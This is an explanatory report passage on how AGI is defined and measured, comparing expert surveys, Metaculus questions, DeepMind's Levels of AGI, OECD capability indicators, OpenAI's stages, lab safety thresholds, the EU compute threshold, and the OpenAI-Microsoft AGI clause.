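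In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest two misreadings. People may include physical work when they think about jobs but forget it when they think about tasks. Despite the instruction, they may also consider whether employers would actually use machines for a job, rather than whether machines *could* do it. Both misreadings seem plausible and match requirements in the table of definitions above. If respondents did misread the questions in these ways, they were adding physical skill and deployment to a definition that did not change on either point.

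The wording of the questions also affected answers throughout the survey. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching a milestone, and the other half gave probabilities for years the survey team chose. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. The 2047 figure combines both groups' answers. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts.

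Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and gets a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Some of the change comes from a different method of averaging. Combining the answers makes sense if both versions of the question describe the same event, but less sense if respondents had different events in mind. Adamczewski also recommends giving a range of years instead of a single date, which is easier to accept. He found that the 2047 figure got far more coverage than the 2116 one, so many readers will have seen only the earlier date.

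### Thresholds, respondents and newer surveys

A small change in the threshold can matter as much as the choice between tasks and jobs. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw a 50 percent chance that AI could automate 90 percent of the tasks people do for pay within 25 years. For 99 percent of those tasks, the median was 50 years. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time, so a forecast for "most tasks" is very different from one for "nearly all tasks".

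Forecasts also depend on who is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040, which is before the year the AI Impacts forecast reaches 50 percent.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods. The 2023 results came from researchers who had only just seen GPT-4, so they are old evidence about a fast-moving field.

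The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more recent. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. In the round of April and May 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, AGI had to meet these conditions:

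- it is commercially available
- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports could easily omit this condition. A rough calculation from the experts' two medians gives an unconditional 50 percent chance by the late 2050s.

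This definition is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical work, lets a system fail at a tenth of the tasks, and allows it to cost more than a person. The experts still gave a later date than the 2023 researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence. The panel's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because it requires a product on sale, compares that product with very good professionals, and requires most of the panel to agree. The two groups also consist of different people, so the definitions alone can't explain the difference in dates.

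Recent forecasts have tended to be too slow. The same panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, that AI experts and he himself had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. It would be reasonable to move the surveys' dates earlier, though success on software tasks would not show when machines will be able to do every job.

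### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, defines general AI by listing conditions a system must meet. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another, with harder conditions, about the first "general" AI system. In both, a single unified system has to meet every condition, so a collection of specialist programs doesn't count.

The user Anthony (2020) posted the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Its four conditions describe things a typical college-educated person can do. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, judged in February 2026 that AI had met three of them in equivalent form. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the harder question's conditions.

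| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Met in equivalent form, by GPT-4.5 |
| Weakly general | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in Winograd schemas, a test of common sense | Met, by GPT-3 on Mollick's account |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score met, by GPT-4; training limit doubtful |
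| Weakly general | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms | Apparently not met |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | Apparently not met |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body | Apparently not met |
| General | Average at least 90 percent on a question set covering many academic subjects | Met |
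| General | Solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably met |

The limit on training data was a sensible way to stop a system from memorising the exam in 2020, but it quickly became outdated. Developers now train models on so much of the internet that a leading model has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, yet few people would say those papers are why it can do school mathematics.

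The game is an even odder obstacle. In 2018 Uber's Go-Explore, a specialist program, got through all the rooms, but it could do nothing else and needed far more practice than the question allows. A general model has to manage both the game and everything else. AI companies have little to gain from proving their best model can play a game from 1984, so lack of interest may partly explain the delay.

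The question has four concrete conditions, but whether a system meets them can still depend on a small panel's judgement. Under the rules, which Our World in Data (2023) reprints, the evidence can be either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date on which somebody first described the system publicly, which could be well before the vote.

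In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The middle half of the forecasts for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The two forecasts have moved differently. The median for the general system moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median for the weakly general system had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It then stopped getting closer: it was October 2027 in the autumn of 2025, slipped to June 2028 by about the middle of 2026, and then came back to September 2027. AI improved a great deal over that period, so forecasters are probably now mostly predicting when somebody will demonstrate the last condition and have it accepted. The median for the general system also depends heavily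 on robotics, so a jump in reasoning ability might hardly move it.

On Manifold, a prediction market, one user defined AGI more loosely, as AI that can perform any intellectual task that a human can, including learning quickly and from experience. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that this wording is closer to what people mean by the term, and that it may explain why the two sites' forecasts differed. But the question is also much harder to settle, because a sceptic can always name another intellectual task.

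### Matching the definition to the purpose

A good rule is to choose the definition of AGI for which meeting the threshold would change the decision being made. If no definition's threshold would change it, there is little reason to argue about whether a system is AGI.

An employment ministry planning for job losses needs an economic definition, but the charter's "most economically valuable work" is too vague to plan with. The ministry would do better to name the occupations, set a maximum cost, and give separate dates for when AI could do the work and when employers are likely to use it. It also has to include physical jobs explicitly, because a forecast for office work is of little use in planning for care homes or building sites.

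The cognitive-task definition better suits a researcher comparing systems, provided the researcher specifies which tasks and which people it refers to. A company buying an assistant that must get better at its particular work should follow Marcus and require flexibility and reliability, because a definition based on breadth would include a product that never learns. If a system only needs to do many kinds of task, the term "general AI" is enough, and "AGI" would only cause misunderstanding.

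People concerned about very rapid progress may need to act before AI reaches any of these thresholds. Todd recommends watching for AI that can automate coding, and then AI research, because either could speed up further progress and arrive before AI that can do most other jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise predicts an "automated coder" able to replace an AI company's entire software engineering staff. A system could do this and still be unable to run a shop, so a government that waited for AGI under OpenAI's definition might respond too late.

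A bet or contract needs concrete conditions, like those on Metaculus, and a named judge for disputes. Its drafters should check that each condition still measures something they care about and that somebody has a reason to demonstrate it. Otherwise, a payment meant to depend on human-level AI could depend instead on a narrow condition such as performance in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

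## Placing a system on a scale of general capability

A definition of AGI only establishes whether a system qualifies, while a scale of levels can also show how far it is from the threshold. The best-known scale is Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first published in 2023 and revised in September 2025. The OECD and OpenAI have built their own scales, which measure different things.

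### The six principles behind Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine accounts of AGI, including those of Marcus, Suleyman and OpenAI, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Count mental tasks and leave out physical ones. Include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help.
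4. Judge what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to that use.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

A system can be capable of more than it achieves in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But they suggest that it may only have been "Competent" in practice, because good prompts were so hard to write that skilled users sold theirs on a marketplace. They want tests to come close to ordinary use, so someone rating a product should try it with typical users' prompts and record the results of expert prompting separately.

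### The levels and their cut-offs

The scale has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general version. The examples come from Morris and colleagues, who call the placements approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
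| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

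The percentiles for levels 2 to 4 refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Finnish is compared with people who know Finnish, not with the general public. This makes "Competent" more demanding than it sounds. A typical accountant lacks the skills of a typical translator, programmer or lawyer, so depending on the tasks, perhaps no single person would qualify as a Competent AGI.

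A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging overall.

The scale also shows how much definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI, and those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman to Competent AGI. They think the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional AGI better. Someone using the first definition could therefore announce AGI at level 1, while someone using OpenAI's would wait for level 4.

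The definition of the top level is less settled. Superintelligence at level 5 means outperforming every human across a wide range of tasks, and might include abilities no person has, such as communicating with animals. *From AGI to ASI*, a later DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, sets a far higher bar. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*, a superintelligence would have to outperform a team of tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field.

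### Ratings that have aged

The 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the September 2023 assessment of public systems. Its rating of Competent AGI as "not yet achieved" therefore applies to early versions of ChatGPT and its rivals, and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Todd applied the scale again in early 2026 and still arrived at Emerging, but the scores underneath had changed a great deal. He considered the models of the time superhuman at reading and recalling text. He also rated them expert-level at coding tasks of several hours and at mathematical questions with known answers, although Morris and colleagues had put mathematics at the Emerging level. Todd thought the models were still worse than almost everyone at these things:

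- managing a project that takes more than a couple of days
- finding their way around visually, even on some simple websites
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them
- learning from more than about a week of experience
- knowing how confident to be in a statement

That list is also becoming outdated. The consultancy Forrester notes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that AI went in six months from failing ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people find manageable, to solving it.

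Legg, one of the original team's eight members, has come closest to giving a newer rating. In September 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). In the institute's launch essay, Legg and two colleagues write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg also kept to his forecast of a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in the *Financial Times* interview, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026).

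Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI" would also cover rare human achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory. Minimal AGI is close to the definition that Morris and colleagues matched to the Competent level, so Legg apparently doesn't put even GPT-6 Astra at that level. His opinion is informed, but it isn't accompanied by the task-by-task scores needed for a rating.

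### How many tasks count as "most"?

Even with those scores, two careful testers could put the same system at different levels, because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and on what share of them a general system must reach the standard. They require "most" cognitive tasks, which ordinarily means more than half, and write that a system passing the "majority" of a future benchmark could be assumed to have the level. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100.

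Suppose a tester draws up 100 tasks and gets these results for one system:

| Level | Tasks at exactly this level | Tasks at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | 5 | 5 |
| Exceptional | 10 | 15 |
| Expert | 25 | 40 |
| Competent | 40 | 80 |
| Emerging | 15 | 95 |
| Below Emerging | 5 | 100 |

The system is at the 50th percentile or better on 80 percent of the tasks. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but only an Emerging AGI if "most" means at least 90 percent.

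A third, even stricter reading comes from Morris and colleagues' statement that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. If the five tasks at the bottom of the table fit that description, the system might not even count as Emerging.

The choice of tasks can also change the result. Suppose the system is Competent or better on 80 tasks, 20 of which involve programming. The tester splits those 20 into 120 smaller tasks, and the system passes them all. It now passes 180 of 200 tasks, or 90 percent, and qualifies as Competent under the stricter pass mark without having improved. Grouping tasks into broad areas and giving each area a fixed weight would prevent this. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, which makes it harder to train for the test. Results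 from different years are then comparable only if someone runs the old systems on the new tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises two further problems. The link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. The lack of a procedure matters because Google DeepMind wrote the scale and also builds systems that people rate on it. The same paper credits the scale for using several levels, because this makes it harder to change the criteria once a system has met them.

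The division into narrow and general is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels would help classify the broad structural-biology systems, which fit neither column well. DeepMind researchers have since called *Levels of AGI* a "first step", and Burnell and colleagues have proposed a framework that scores mental abilities separately.

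The scale is still useful, since the percentiles give a clear meaning to a score on a single task. The overall label is its weak point, because it depends on a pass mark and a task list that each tester has to supply.

### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy by how people and AI divide the work. The last column gives the capability level at which they think each arrangement is likely to work well enough for people to adopt it.

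| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
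| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A general system can often fill a role at a lower overall level than a narrow system would need, because it may be much better at that role's task than at most others. An Emerging AGI can therefore be a useful consultant on the subjects where it performs best.

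Capability limits how much autonomy makes sense, but people may have good reasons to choose less. Morris and colleagues use driving as an example. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners and driving examiners will need cars without automation. Some people will drive for pleasure, and others will have to take over when bad weather stops the sensors from working. A law firm might likewise let a very capable model check contracts but not send them, because the firm is liable for mistakes.

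People can also give a system more autonomy than it can handle. Companies already sell assistants that act with little supervision, although Morris and colleagues listed such assistants as "not yet unlocked". Selling a product as an agent doesn't put it at autonomy level 5, because they assume that a level 5 agent acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. An agent that runs unsupervised but deletes the wrong files doesn't meet that description.

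### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The indicators use nine scales, each for a different human ability, instead of one overall level. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives ratings for the best systems of November 2024, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* adds some separate ratings for language models.

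| Ability | Rating | Systems behind the rating | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
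| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialist vision systems | Not given |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Not applicable |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Not applicable |

The main column combines the creativity of a board-game program, the problem solving of a logistics planner and the language of a chatbot, so it does not describe any single system. For placing one product, the descriptions of the levels are more useful than the published ratings.

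The OECD's scale also has a problem with "most". To earn a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability that the level describes. Language models barely reached level 3 for language, because they still made things up, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along. But the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines a rating to mean that AI can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, although any particular system may lack some. By that definition, the rating for language looks too generous.

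The steps on each scale don't have to be equally large, so a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The expert group put steps that AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, which the OECD says indirectly explains why every rating came out at 2 or 3. The scales are also inconsistent about how hard some problems are. Language models stop making things up only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

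The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This benchmark is stricter than Competent AGI because it requires every aspect of each ability and includes handling objects and controlling a robot. It would also need a rule, like the one in the Metaculus questions, that a single system must meet every condition.

The ratings are now two years old and leave out later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and the agents released in 2025. The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but in the middle of that year it still described the indicators as a beta version with systems at levels 2 and 3. By then, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* listed a new measure that compares the indicators with the requirements of different occupations, but no new ratings. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds AI closest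 to the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from those of jobs that involve responsibility and understanding other people.

At least one reason for the old ratings has weakened. The OECD kept knowledge, learning and memory at level 3 partly because no agent had shown that it could learn step by step from interacting with the world. The agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested has since done so, but only in four limited environments. This is some evidence of a level 4 ability, but not enough to raise the rating.

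### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a five-stage scale in July 2024, as Bloomberg reported at the time:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can come up with new inventions.
5. Organisations can do all the work of a whole organisation.

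Executives told staff that OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second. Leading products now hold conversations, reason through hard problems and work as agents, so the list was a fair guide to where the company was heading.

The scale is a poor tool for classification because its stages describe different kinds of thing. Reasoning is an ability, acting for several days also requires autonomy, and running an organisation depends partly on how many copies of a system work together. Only the stage for reasoners includes a comparison with humans. The scale doesn't specify how often an agent has to succeed, or whether one modest invention makes a system an innovator.

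Systems don't have to climb the stages in order. AlphaZero found strategies that surprised expert players, which is a kind of innovation, but it can't hold a conversation. An agent can also work for days and do the job badly, so if a product is described as having reached stage 3, we know what kind of work it attempts but very little about how well it does that work.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

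Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would give engineers and lawmakers a common language for AGI, as the levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the six driving levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, although the car may give warnings. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 4 it drives itself and deals with its own failures, but only in certain conditions, such as one part of a city. At level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

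The numbers look alike across these scales, but they rank different things:

| Scale | What it ranks | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance compared with skilled adults | Expert: the 90th percentile |
| Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels | How people and AI divide the work | Collaborator: they work as equals |
| OECD indicators | Progress towards one human ability | For language: reliable command of meaning, in speech and images as well as text |
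| OpenAI's stages | The kind of work a system does | Agents |
| Driving automation | Who drives, and in what conditions | The car drives in set conditions, but a person must take over on request |

The driving levels mostly describe who is responsible for what, so they resemble the autonomy scale more than the capability scale. They don't measure how well a car drives, so a bad level 4 car could crash more often than a level 2 car with an attentive driver. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the car to do, not on what percentile of human drivers the car matches.

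Driving is also a single, fairly well-defined activity. Engineers can list what it involves: steering, controlling speed, noticing hazards and responding when something fails. Nobody has an agreed list for general intelligence, so it is hard to say what counts as "most tasks". Morris and colleagues would put even a car at the highest level of driving automation in the narrow column of their scale.

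On the driving scale, a level 4 rating includes the conditions in which it applies, such as the area, weather and speed. Capability ratings could usefully do the same. For instance, a system could be rated Expert at contract law in English, with access to a legal database, on jobs of up to a day.

Level names, like level numbers, can mean different things on different scales. Forrester calls the first of its four stages "competent AGI" and says it is now arriving, but it means a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues use "Competent AGI" for level 2 of their scale, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Forrester could therefore be right even if no system has reached that level.

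### Placing a system and reporting mixed levels

Levels of AGI is the best of these scales for an overall placement, because its cut-offs refer to something people can measure. The OECD's scales are better for showing which abilities a system lacks. For a placement on Levels of AGI, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Name the scale and its version, and decide whether to rate the system as narrow or general.
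2. Fix the list of tasks and the weight of each area before testing. Include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
3. Choose the pass mark in advance. A figure of 90 percent fits "a very high percentage" better than a bare majority does.
4. For each task, find the system's percentile among adults who have the skill, and convert it to a level.
5. Add up the share of tasks at each level or higher, and award the highest level whose share reaches the pass mark.
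6. Repeat the last step with a pass mark of just over half. If the label changes, report both.
7. List the tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.
8. Give the autonomy level at which people actually use the system, separately from its capability.

Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels in a model's documentation. The entry for the 100-task system above could be: "This system is Emerging AGI at a 90 percent pass mark and Competent AGI at a simple majority. It is Competent or better on 80 tasks, Expert or better on 40, and below an unskilled person on five, which are listed. It operates at autonomy level 2 when used as a consultant." A buyer who needs one of those five tasks can then rule the system out, whichever label the seller uses.

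## Applying tiers that trigger safeguards, legal duties or contract terms

Some capability tiers are designed so that when a system reaches one, a laboratory adds safeguards, a company notifies a regulator, or a business partner loses part of a licence. A rating of Emerging or Competent on Levels of AGI has no automatic consequences.

Most of these thresholds depend little on generality. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would cross a biology threshold even if it were very bad at law and chess. Mistakes also have worse consequences here than on a descriptive scale, and the people who decide whether a system has crossed a threshold often have money at stake.

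### What the laboratories' thresholds cover

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that under the laboratories' safety frameworks, a developer identifies in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The developer then tests its models for these capabilities and uses the results in decisions about development and release.

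| Developer and framework | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Lower threshold: significant help with known types of weapon. Higher threshold: help with novel ones | Automating or dramatically speeding up research |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": helps novices create known threats. "Critical": helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does the whole job itself | "High": like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research |
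| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress well beyond its historical rate, or fully automates a Google AI research team |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has one for manipulating people, and Anthropic has one for opportunities to commit high-stakes sabotage.

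The companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a "High" model, and also during development for a "Critical" one. Google DeepMind sets the alert level in its early-warning tests below the actual threshold, so that staff have time to prepare a response.

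A laboratory may apply extra safeguards to a model without knowing whether it has crossed the capability threshold that requires them, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This is sensible, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack, but it makes the announcement of such safeguards weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 and biology

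Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as reaching the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns whether a model could help people make novel weapons worse than those experts already know about.

That is much harder to test than help for beginners. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test of help for beginners in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a related trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

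A result like that is reassuring about novices using 2025 models, but it provides little evidence about specialists using Mythos 5.2. Testing the higher threshold directly would mean asking experts to design a new weapon, which nobody should do. Testers have to use harmless research problems and judge how far success on those would carry over to weapon design.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt seems justified, because a test can show that a model falls below a threshold without showing how close it is, and abilities sometimes arrive quickly. That same month, AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore best read as applying to one model at one date.

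### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold, whereas the laboratories rely on judgement. Its definition of a general-purpose model depends on breadth, and it adds a stricter tier for models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in that tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

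Engineers can estimate the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

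The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave, and it must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the computing threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users.

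The Commission's guidelines count the computation used in later rounds of training as well as the first, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to a later stage. But the total leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, and the tools people connect to it. It also isn't adjusted for efficiency, so if engineers find a way to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation, a model that would have been over the threshold falls below it.

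California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said a threshold that high could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had since June recommended 10^25 for large developers.

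David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had made the opposite complaint a few days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objections that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the costs could fall on smaller developers. McCandlish's figures weaken the first objection, because some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations Sacks had in mind. The second objection is fair, but a law can address it by also considering the developer's size, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

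Efficient training also threatens plans for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong points out that many such plans rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, which works only if dangerous models need them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that McCandlish's wording does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations.

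### "Precursor" traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

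A developer might learn that a system was superintelligent only after building it, so a ban on superintelligence alone could come too late. Precursor traits are meant to stop the work earlier, but they have to be chosen so that the ban takes effect in time without covering ordinary software that millions of people use. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill's traits are too close to ordinary software and would criminalise today's AI.

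Supporters could answer that a bill to pause advanced AI is supposed to affect today's leading systems. But a legislator who wants to stop the next model without outlawing the current one needs to define advanced AI by traits that existing systems lack.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This is closer to the danger that worries many researchers, but it still needs a cut-off. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as already automating more and more of the work of building their successors. A ban on any AI contribution would stop what the laboratories already do, while a ban on full automation would allow AI to do all the work as long as a person still approved it.

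### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large commercial contract depended on whether AGI existed. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so it had to apply the charter's vague phrase "most economically valuable work" to a question in which OpenAI had a large financial interest.

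The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, which requires systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, but it also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity, so a highly capable system in a crowded market could fail the test.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 either way. The panel removed the conflict of interest, but what counted as AGI remained ambiguous because the announcement gave the experts no definition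 to apply.

In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI trigger for payments, although both had strong reasons to define AGI precisely. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman's reference to "the AGI era" in September 2026 therefore had no effect on the payments.

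### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

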